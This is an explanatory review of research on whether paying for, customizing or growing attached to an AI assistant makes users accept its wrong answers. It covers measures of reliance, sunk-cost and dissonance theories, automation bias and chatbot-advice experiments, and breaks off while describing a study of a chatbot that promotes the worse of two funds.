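# Does financial and emotional investment distort users' trust in AI assistants?

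## What distorted trust means and how it is measured

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions, drafts documents and writes code in response to requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast body of text to produce fluent text. That text can be wrong, and often only the user is in a position to notice. Many users have by then invested in the assistant by paying a monthly fee, spending hours setting it up, writing something long with its help, or growing fond of it. This investment might change how they judge its output.

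Suppose a woman who runs a small shop and does her own accounts pays monthly for an AI assistant. She has written two pages of standing instructions for it, drafted her business plan with it, and come to like its manner. She asks whether she can deduct the cost of a van, and the assistant answers using a tax rule that lapsed two years ago. She files her return on that basis. Would she have caught the mistake if the assistant had been free and she had neither configured it nor cared about it?

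### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust here means a user's belief or feeling that an assistant will give good output. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance means accepting the output, following it or acting on it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. The shopkeeper might doubt the answer about the van and use it anyway because the return is due at midnight.

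Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Trust calibration is the match between how much a user trusts or relies on an assistant and how often the assistant is right. An investment distorts trust if it makes that match worse. An investment can also raise trust without distorting it, for instance when the user has good reason to trust the assistant more.

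Questionnaires alone cannot distinguish these cases. In the experiment behind *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants rated how related they felt to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust. Higher ratings correlated modestly with more accurate decisions (0.26), but also with more overreliance (0.22), which works against the user's interests. Features of the task can also change how much people rely on an AI without a matching change in the trust they report, according to earlier work cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026).

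### Four things a user can invest

Money is the simplest investment to define, as either a subscription or a price per use. It is hard to study because, in ordinary life, a fee often buys a better model, which the payer may be right to trust more.

Users customize an assistant when they change it themselves, such as by giving it standing instructions, a name or a tone of voice. Changes that the system makes by itself are called personalization. Here too, the user's effort may improve the output as well as their opinion of it.

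Co-creation is producing a text, plan, image or program jointly with an assistant. A shopkeeper who wrote her business plan with an assistant is partly checking her own work when she looks for errors, and it may be hard to tell which sentences are hers.

Emotional investment means attachment to the assistant, which includes liking, loyalty and a sense of companionship. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attachment could increase reliance in practical tasks as well as emotional ones, but lists the relationship as a question for future research.

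Psychological theory offers reasons why financial or emotional investment might make users scrutinize an AI assistant either less or more, so the direction of the effect has to be measured.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the relevant measurement comes from a procedure that psychologists devised for advice between people. One participant, the judge, estimates an unknown quantity. The judge then sees an estimate from an advisor, who may be another person or a computer, and gives a final answer. Comparing the two answers shows how far the advice moved the judge. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, defines as

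weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose the judge has to date a historical event. The first guess is 1960, the advice is 1980 and the final answer is 1972. The judge has moved 12 of the 20 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.6. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it outright scores 1.

The formula has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero, and researchers drop those cases. The vertical bars also hide whether a person moved toward the advice or away from it. In one of Gino's illustrations, a person first answers 1970, reads advice of 1965 and settles on 1980. The formula gives 2, even though the person moved away from the advice. Gino recorded values above 1 as 1, the score for complete acceptance. Few cases needed this change (at most 3% in the first two experiments),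 and excluding them did not alter the results. *Advice Taking When the Stakes Are High* (2025) gives the formula without the bars, so the same answer would score −2.

Such choices can matter when comparing studies. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight of advice of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. These figures exclude cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast, and the remaining values were trimmed to between 0 and 1. A different estimate in the same paper, pooled across participants, gives a weight of 0.55 for the personal AI.

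A high weight on advice can be justified. If judge and advisor are equally well informed, the best weight on average is 0.5, which splits the difference, because some of their errors cancel out. If the advisor knows more, the best weight is higher. When their errors are independent and neither leans systematically high or low, the weight that minimizes the expected squared error is J / (J + A), where J is the variance of the judge's errors and A is the variance of the advisor's. An advisor whose typical error is half the judge's has a quarter of the variance, so the best weight is 0.8.

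People tend to give advice too little weight. Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* found that respondents put more weight on their own opinions than on the advice. An investment that increases the weight users give to an assistant's advice may therefore correct a mistake. Whether it does depends on how good the advice is, which the weight doesn't measure.

### When the answer is simply right or wrong

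Many questions put to an assistant have answers that don't fall on a scale, such as whether a van is deductible. Researchers study these by comparing the user's first answer, the advice and the final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible outcomes. A user whose first answer is right and who then gets wrong advice can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (overreliance). A user whose first answer is wrong and who then gets right advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance).

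If a user's first answer matches the AI's advice, researchers cannot infer reliance. Had the shopkeeper already believed in the lapsed tax rule, her acceptance of the answer would not show whether she trusted the assistant. Researchers handle such cases differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. The older approach, used in 10 of them, counts a user as overrelying if they start wrong, receive wrong advice and stay wrong. A newer approach, also used in 10, excludes that user, so the same behaviour can produce two different rates of overreliance.

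Of the 22 experiments in the review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Some also recorded how often users agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but these measures do not distinguish good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI at the right times. They add that researchers have seldom tracked how reliance develops over repeated use. This is a serious gap for this question because people build up most of their investment in an assistant over weeks or months.

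Distorted trust is harder to measure in chat. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the judge-advisor method needs the user's contribution to be clearly separate from the AI's, which it isn't in a long conversation. An answer may also be partly right, and a user may accept its reasoning but reject its recommendation, or the reverse. The paper's suggestions include controlled studies with planted errors, in which researchers compare how often users rely on the output with how often it is correct.

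### A worked example with 100 questions

Accuracy is the most popular of these measures, but it can mislead, as an invented example shows. An assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions, and users who reject its answer work out their own, which is right half the time. A free user accepts 90% of the assistant's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, while a paying user accepts 95% and 70%. The last column shows the result if the fee also buys a model that is right on 90 questions and the paying user's acceptance rates stay the same.

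| | Free user, 80 right | Payer, 80 right | Payer, 90 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 85.5 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct after rejecting the assistant's answer | 10 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Final score | 82 | 81 | 89.25 |

On the same model, the two users score one point apart, and a study of ordinary size would probably find no difference, even though the payer accepts 14 errors and the free user accepts 8. With the better model, the payer scores about 89 and accepts 7 errors to the free user's 8, and so looks more careful. Only the acceptance rates show the change. The free user is 50 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, while the payer is only 25 points more likely.

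The payer's light checking is reasonable as long as every mistake is equally serious. A free user who kept their old habits after switching to the better model would score 88.5, slightly less than the payer. With these acceptance rates, accepting nearly everything gives the higher total once the assistant is right on more than about 86 questions in 100. Light checking is hard to defend when a single accepted error can ruin a tax return, because on the better model the payer's habits would let through 7 errors, compared with 4 for the free user's.

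The overall acceptance rate is no better a guide. Schoeffer and colleagues say a person over-relies on an AI when they follow more of its recommendations than it gets right. The free user accepts exactly 80 answers from an assistant that is right on 80, so by that standard they do not over-rely, even though 8 of the answers they accept are wrong and 8 of those they reject are right. In Schoeffer and colleagues' example, a person follows 7 of 10 yes-or-no recommendations from an AI that is right on 7. The person's final accuracy can range from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7 they follow.

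Real data can show the same offsetting. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants received AI recommendations, some with a predicted outcome. When they saw the predicted outcome, they seemed to override fewer of the wrong recommendations (29.1%) and follow more of the right ones (83.8%). These effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% across all three conditions. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

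Studies of investment therefore have to measure acceptance of correct and incorrect output separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) did this for AI advice in general. Where it had participants' first answers, it kept only the cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's, and then calculated separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice.

A user who accepts a wrong answer has not necessarily judged badly. Someone who cannot check an answer, but knows that the assistant is usually right, may do best to follow it even though it will sometimes be wrong. For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to calling reliance appropriate only when the AI turns out to be right. They compare a real user with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and split the user's shortfall into two parts: reliance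 loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The two losses call for different remedies. A paying user who has become more accepting across the board might need only a reminder of the assistant's error rate, whereas one who has stopped reading the answers closely needs a reason to read them again.

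### Why payers and non-payers are hard to compare

Researchers cannot observe the same person at the same time both with and without a subscription, so they have to compare groups. The obvious comparison, between people who pay and people who do not, is subject to selection, because differences that existed before the investment led some people to invest.

Suppose that, of 100 users, 50 are trusting and accept 70% of wrong answers, while the other 50 are sceptical and accept 40%. Forty of the trusting users and ten of the sceptical ones take out a subscription. Payers then accept 64% of wrong answers on average and non-payers 46%. This 18-point gap appears even though paying has not changed how often any user accepts wrong answers.

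Gino raised this problem about people who choose to buy advice. If buyers are less sure of themselves than the average person, they will rely more on any advice, paid or free. In a survey, selection could also make payment appear to reduce overreliance if some subscribers are heavy users who know from experience where an assistant tends to fail. Or trust may come before payment, when someone finds a free assistant dependable and decides to pay for more of it.

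Researchers can adjust for some of these differences, but only the ones they thought to measure. Gino found no reliable difference in confidence between buyers and non-buyers, but still judged that this check did not fully remove the concern. The stronger remedy is to assign investment at random and give everyone output of the same quality. This is feasible when the investment is a small fee or an hour of configuring, but much harder when it is a year's subscription, and experimenters cannot assign someone a long-standing fondness for an assistant.

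## Why investment might raise or lower scrutiny

Economists and psychologists developed most of the relevant theory decades before AI assistants existed. The theories differ on what investment changes and on whether it leads users to check less or more. A paying user might come to think better of the assistant, or might rely on it more without thinking better of it.

### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has spent and cannot recover. Since no later choice can bring it back, it should not influence the person's next decision, but it often does. In *From Cashews to Nudges*, the economist Thaler (2018) recalls skipping a game with a friend because of a snowstorm. The friend remarked that they would have gone if they had paid full price for the tickets.

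Thaler (1980), in *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice*, explained such behaviour by the way people feel losses: each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss grows with its square root, the snowstorm counts as a loss of 16, and the pleasure of the game is 4. Someone with a free ticket is indifferent, because the pain of the journey (√16 = 4) cancels the pleasure. Someone who paid 9 for the ticket compares staying at home, −√9 = −3, with going, 4 − √(16 + 9) = −1, and goes. In general, if G is the pleasure of the game, c the cost of the storm, p the price of the ticket and L(x) the pain of losing x, the buyer goes when

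G − L(c + p) > −L(p)

The buyer and the person with the free ticket expect an equally good game (G). The buyer goes only because the storm adds less pain when someone already has a loss.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, added the wish not to appear wasteful as a motive. They asked students to imagine two identical cooked TV dinners, one of which had cost $3 and the other $5. The students had to choose one to eat and throw the other away. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner.

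This theory predicts that people who pay for an AI assistant will use it more but will not think more highly of it. The shopkeeper with the van would ask the assistant her question, and perhaps act on the answer, because she has paid for the month and does not want to waste it. But she would give the assistant the same rating as a user who had paid nothing.

Arkes and Blumer's best-known test took place at a university theatre. The first 60 people to ask for a $15 season ticket were randomly assigned to pay $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, while the discounted groups used 3.32 and 3.29. In the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed reliably. The evidence is thin for such a famous result because the analysis covered 54 people, the overall test found no reliable effect of the discount, and the first-half differences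 reached the usual threshold only in one-sided tests. If subscriptions work the same way, the effect of paying on use should fade over time, although a monthly charge would keep renewing it.

Another of their scenarios shows how easily the effect of a sunk cost can be confused with the effect of a price. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose the $100 trip. Other students imagined that they had won a free choice between the same two trips, and 44 of 86 (51%) still chose the $100 trip. These students had spent nothing, so the price itself may have made the trip look better. The results were also unstable, as only 34% chose the $100 trip in a further run with 181 students.

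### Replications of the sunk-cost effect

*Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 2001 study by Dilip Soman, who had found that money people have already spent (sunk money) affects their decisions, but that sunk time largely does not. It was a registered replication, meaning that reviewers approved the methods and analysis before anyone collected the data. In it, 821 American adults read Soman's scenarios online. In one, about choosing a project to work on, sunk money had an effect of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 in the original, and sunk time had an effect of 0.32, compared with 0.02. A scenario about theatre and concert tickets still showed a difference between time and money, but a smaller one (0.38, compared with 0.61). If sunk time does count, an evening spent writing instructions for an assistant could make a user as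 reluctant to give it up as a fee does.

Zhu and Feldman, in *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, repeated three small studies that Arkes published in 1996, this time with 659 participants. Two of the three results held up, with smaller effects. In one, participants imagined owning a company that had nearly finished developing a tent when a competitor launched a better, cheaper one. They were more likely to finish the project if the alternative was to sell it for scrap than if a buyer could use it, but the effect fell from 0.23 to 0.09. In the other, participants still tended to think that a man who had turned down a discounted three-film ticket would be less willing to pay full price for a third film.

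The scenario that failed to replicate is the one closest to the shopkeeper's case. Participants imagined owning tax software that a change in the law had made obsolete, and decided whether to buy a new version for $50. In the 1996 study, 11 of 29 people chose to buy it when the $50 price included a rebate for the old program, compared with 3 of 26 when it did not. In the replication, the effect shrank from 0.27 to 0.03. But participants did not see the scenario without a rebate as more wasteful, so the failure may be due more to a poor scenario than to a wrong theory.

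All of these participants imagined their losses. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) also questions, as its title indicates, how reliable such scenarios are. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) used real work and real money instead. Participants counted letters in blocks of Latin text to earn a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. They could then swap it for free for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. Of the 268 people who had earned the worse ticket, 23% kept it, compared with 7% of the 197 people who received it without working.

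Based on these figures, about a third of the effect comes from just having the ticket, and the rest from having worked for it. The comparison is imperfect because only people who did the task well enough earned a ticket, while everyone in the second group got one. Most people in both groups swapped.

*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* also measured behavior in two experiments. Participants persisted more after investing effort even when stopping would waste nothing, which Arkes and Blumer's preferred explanation does not easily account for. They also persisted more when a partner had made the effort. A worker might therefore stay with an assistant because a colleague had spent a week setting it up.

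Other economists are more doubtful. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) calls the sunk cost effect "empirically elusive" and argues that assigning discounts, as in the theatre study, may not be a good way to produce it. A test of AI subscriptions that gives some users a cheaper rate could have the same problem. Past investment probably does make people more likely to persist, but the effect is smaller and less dependable than the early studies suggested.

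### Continuing is not the same as believing

Nearly all of this research is about whether people continue with something, while overreliance on an AI assistant is about whether they accept a false statement. An effect on whether people continue does not establish an effect on what they believe, because a person can finish a film they think is bad.

There is some evidence that sunk costs go with more optimistic beliefs about a project. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival launched a better one. If the company had already spent most of the budget, 41 of 48 students would spend the rest, compared with 10 of 60 who would spend the same amount if it had spent nothing. In a follow-up, students who read the first version put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, and those who read the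 second put it at 34%.

Arkes and Hutzel (2000), in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, tested whether the rosier view causes people to continue, and found that people did not need it to keep investing. They gave the plane scenario to 148 students and told half of them that a marketing department with a good record put the chance of success at 34%. Those students' own estimates were nearly the same with a sunk cost (37% on average) as without one (35%). Yet 26 of 37 invested when there was a sunk cost, compared with 11 of 38 when there was not.

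In a second experiment, with 230 students in the analysis, estimates averaged 57% among students who made them after deciding whether to invest and 50% among those who made them before. Arkes and Hutzel conclude that people raise their estimates to justify a decision they have already made. The data only partly support this. Students who declined to invest had no spending to justify, but the effect of timing did not differ reliably between them and the students who invested. And when students estimated the chances of a fully funded plane, their estimates were about the same whether the company had already spent 90% of the money (68%) or 10% (69%).

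Ronayne and colleagues distinguish the sunk-cost effect from the sunk-cost fallacy. Someone shows the effect if spending resources on an option makes them more likely to choose it, even though the spending doesn't change what the option is worth to them. They commit the fallacy if they also wrongly believe that the option is the better one. A user who keeps a mediocre assistant because they have already paid for it shows the effect. They commit the fallacy only if they also think the assistant is better than the alternatives.

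The effect of sunk costs also depends on what the user spent the money or work on. If the shopkeeper pays for each answer, ignoring one wastes the money she spent on it. If she pays for a subscription, she can reject the answer about the van and still get her money's worth from later answers. Sunk costs should therefore have the most influence on how users judge a single answer when they pay by the answer, or when an error would force them to discard their own work, such as a business plan whose figures all assume that the van is deductible.

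### Dissonance and effort justification

Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that paying for an assistant can lead users to think better of its answers. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when they hold inconsistent beliefs, and that they try to relieve it. A user who chose to pay for an assistant but finds its answers mediocre cannot undo the payment, but can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the answers are fairly good. The user could instead cancel the subscription, blame their own badly worded questions, or decide that the money was trivial.

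The most widely taught form of the theory predicts a change of opinion only if the investment is of doubtful worth and the person chose it freely. Paying for something excellent creates no conflict. An employee whose firm imposes an assistant can think "they made me use it" and go on disliking it.

Effort justification is the same idea applied to hard work. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills gave women students an embarrassing initiation, a mild one, or none before they joined a discussion group, then played them a deliberately dull discussion. Those who had the embarrassing initiation rated the discussion most highly. By the same reasoning, a user who spent a frustrating weekend configuring an assistant would rate it above an identical one that worked immediately. Arkes and Blumer doubted that this could explain the sunk cost effect, because they observed that people who keep putting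 money into a failing project are usually distressed by it and seldom come to like it.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of dissonance so far, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In the induced-compliance procedure, people argue against their own views. In most laboratories, this meant writing in favour of higher tuition fees. The researchers reminded some students that they were free to refuse and gave others only the instruction. A third group wrote about a neutral topic. The students then rated the unpopular policy from 1 to 9.

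Freedom to refuse made no difference among the 3,822 students in the main analysis. The average rating was 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The 1983 experiment on which the test was based had found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations with ten people in each group. Writing against one's own view did have a small effect. Students who did so freely were 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to the policy than those who wrote on the neutral topic, whose average rating was 2.14.

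Dissonance may explain that small shift, but so may self-persuasion, in which people find their own arguments convincing. Students who argued against their views reported more discomfort. But among those who had been free to refuse, the most uncomfortable ended up least favourable to the policy, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort drove the change. Through self-persuasion, someone who spends an afternoon with an assistant building the case for a new shop may come to believe it without ever feeling any conflict.

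Critics objected that students who did not receive the reminder still felt moderately free, averaging 4.44 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.50 for those who did. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that the corresponding group had felt even freer in nine earlier studies whose results researchers read as support for the theory. They also reviewed 104 studies that had used the procedure and found a median of 13.5 participants per condition. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology would take about 86 per condition.

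Sleegers and colleagues do not regard dissonance theory as disproved, because they tested only one procedure, and it was not effort justification. But a study of AI users would need an effect of free choice to distinguish dissonance from rival explanations, and that effect did not appear in their test. There is currently little solid reason to expect people who chose their subscription to defend the assistant more than people who received the same one from an employer.

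### Price, ownership and attachment

People also use price as a clue to quality, a habit that the economist Tibor Scitovsky analysed in the 1940s. Someone who cannot easily tell a good tax answer from a bad one can still see that one assistant costs $200 a month and another is free. More expensive goods are often better, so the user expects better answers from the paid assistant and reads them less suspiciously. In this case, the user forms a higher opinion of the assistant before seeing any output, and relies on it more as a result.

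Users can infer an assistant's quality from its price even if they haven't paid for it, as when they are on a free trial or know what their employer spends. This inference distorts trust only when they overestimate how much accuracy the price buys. Price-placebo experiments test whether a price can also change how well a product works for its user.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks (2001) proposed that it grows when people control a thing, come to know it closely and put something of themselves into it. Customizing an assistant involves all three. Owners then see the thing partly as an extension of themselves, so they don't want to find faults in it. This predicts that users will be lenient mainly towards what they have made. The shopkeeper might overlook a bad rule in her own standing instructions and still catch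 a mistake about vans. The IKEA effect, people's tendency to overvalue things they have assembled themselves, is closely related.

Emotional attachment could work through the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. A good overall impression of a person influences judgements of their separate qualities, so a user who finds an assistant kind may also think it is accurate. Attachment could also affect users' behaviour without changing their beliefs. A user who suspects an error may let it pass because challenging the assistant would feel unpleasant, as it can with a friend. A questionnaire about accuracy would detect the halo effect but not this reluctance to challenge the assistant.

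### Reasons to expect closer checking

Investment can also make people look harder because it raises the stakes. A shopkeeper who has put 40 hours into a business plan loses much of that work if the plan rests on a lapsed tax rule, so a few minutes of checking is worth more to her than to someone trying out a free assistant. Ronayne and colleagues describe a "reverse sunk cost effect" along similar lines, in which people who have incurred a cost become more averse to risk when they see the next choice as a possible loss. They also cite Chip Heath's argument that people set a budget for an activity and stop once they have spent it, even when going on would be worthwhile. For example, a user who had set aside one evening to set up an assistant might abandon it when the evening was over.

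People who pay for an assistant may also expect more of it. In Richard Oliver's (1980) standard account of consumer satisfaction, buyers judge a product against what they expected of it. The same wrong answer is then more disappointing from a $200 assistant than from a free one, and the paying user should judge it more harshly. But this applies only once the user has noticed an error. Before that, high expectations are a reason not to check, so they could increase overreliance until the user notices a mistake, then reduce it.

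A user who customizes an assistant gets practice in finding its faults. To write good instructions, the user usually has to run the assistant, see where it goes wrong and change the wording. Someone who has done this twenty times may know that it is reliable with letters to suppliers but not with dates. The user may also feel responsible for the results, as a manager does for a junior colleague's work, and so check them.

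Control can also make people complacent. In a study by Ellen Langer that Arkes and Hutzel cite, people who picked their own raffle ticket valued it more than people who received one at random, although picking didn't improve their chances. Whether customizing encourages checking may therefore depend on whether users test their changes. Checking the answers after adding an instruction such as "always cite current law" teaches a user something about the assistant, whereas assuming that the instruction worked only makes the user more confident.

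People may also give up on an assistant after seeing it fail. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. Their participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Invested users tend to use an assistant more, so they have more chances to see it fail and turn against it.

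Algorithm aversion differs from good checking because a user who turns away from an assistant after one mistake accepts fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, and so may exchange overreliance for underreliance. Algorithm aversion also depends on feedback. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw how the forecasts turned out, whereas the shopkeeper may not find out whether the assistant was right about the van until the tax authority writes to her, if it ever does.

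### Where the predictions part

The table shows what each mechanism predicts for a user who has invested, compared with one who has not, when both receive output of the same quality.

| Mechanism | Opinion of the assistant | Wrong answers accepted | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Unchanged at first; may rise after the user acts on the advice | More | The user has spent something that rejecting the answer would waste |
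| Dissonance and effort justification | Higher | More | The user chose the investment freely and the results are doubtful |
| Price as a sign of quality | Higher before any use | More | The user knows the price, whoever paid |
| Psychological ownership | Higher | More, mainly in the user's own instructions and text | The user has shaped or made the thing |
| Emotional attachment | Higher, or unchanged if the user only avoids conflict | More | Liking has had time to grow |
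| Higher stakes | Unchanged | Fewer | An error would spoil valuable work |
| Higher expectations | Higher, then sharply lower | More at first, then fewer | The turn comes when the user notices an error |
| Practice in correcting the assistant | More accurate | Fewer, with right answers still accepted | The user has tested the assistant and seen where it fails |
| Algorithm aversion | Lower | Fewer, but fewer right answers too | The user has seen errors |

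Experimenters can separate several of these explanations by varying who pays and who knows the price. Suppose one group pays $20 for an assistant, another gets it free but is told it normally costs $20, and a third gets it free and isn't told the price. If the first two groups accept equally many wrong answers, and more than the third, users are treating price as a sign of quality. If only the first group accepts more, sunk cost or dissonance is the likelier cause. To tell those two apart, the experimenters could draw lots to decide who pays, which removes the free choice that dissonance is supposed to need but keeps the cost. Gino compared some of these explanations for advice between people.

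If Arkes and Hutzel are right that people adjust their beliefs to fit a decision, a user's trust rating after following an assistant's advice may be a result of relying on it rather than the cause. Researchers therefore need to collect ratings before the user sees the advice, or at least before the user decides what to do with it.

Several mechanisms can also operate in the same person at the same time. A fee might make the shopkeeper expect more, dread waste and care more about mistakes. If these effects cancelled out, an experiment that compared only payers with non-payers would show no average difference, even if payment made beginners accept more errors and experienced users catch more.

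## How often people accept wrong AI advice without any investment

People accept a lot of wrong advice from automated systems that they have never paid for, configured or grown fond of. To measure any added effect of investment, researchers need to know how often people with no investment would accept the same wrong advice.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It can cause errors of omission, where a user misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as the shopkeeper would if she missed a filing deadline that her assistant left out of a list. It can also cause errors of commission, where a user follows a wrong instruction even though other information contradicts it, as she would if she deducted the van on the assistant's advice with the current tax rules open in front of her.

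Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors with a simple flight simulator in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was sometimes wrong.

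On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt when it should have. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On another six occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for students without it.

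The students trusted the aid too little, guessing that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), but this may only mean that students who checked the gauges noticed more of the aid's errors.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

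### Chatbots that give wrong answers

Unlike a cockpit aid, a chatbot can generate arguments for its answer, and the user often has no reliable source to check that answer against. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found in *Trust and reliance on AI* that people followed advice they knew came from an AI even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people questions adapted from a reasoning test in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others. People working alone got about 46% right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Those who could consult the chatbot got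 71% right when it was correct and about 31% when it was wrong.

Across the three experiments, people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, as Kyle Orland reported in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Accuracy fell by only 15 points, partly because people working alone already got more than half of the questions wrong, so many who accepted a wrong answer would have made a mistake anyway.

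Most experiments of this kind force participants to answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let them decline in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. They chose details that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

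In the later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Experiment 4 also showed participants the AI's answer automatically, whereas in the other experiments they had to ask for it.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
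| 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

At the rates in experiment 2, the average person with AI would lose about 38 cents over six questions under the payment rule, compared with 8 cents for someone without it. Yet people with AI were much more confident in their answers. Without stakes, their confidence averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI.

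Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who followed the advice were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that. The newer models the researchers tried answered most of the six questions correctly much of the time, so someone used to a good chatbot had reason to expect a correct answer. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering made sense for anyone who thought their chance of being right was better than even, and participants with both AI and stakes rated their confidence at 74 on average.

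The fall in correct answers is better evidence of overreliance. In experiment 2, people without AI got 28% right and people with it got 10%, so some people with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. These experiments did not include an assistant that is usually right, so it is unknown how far this would happen with one.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested AI advice on a decision with a provably right answer. Participants received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, and the researchers converted the play money into real pay at the end. Each time, participants decided how much to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider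 B charged 6 units and 3%.

If a participant puts in x units per period, the final value of the fund is proportional to

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee)

With 50 units, provider A gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 and provider B gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. With 100 units, A gives 89.2 and B gives 91.2. A is better up to 66 units and B is better from 67, whatever the market does.

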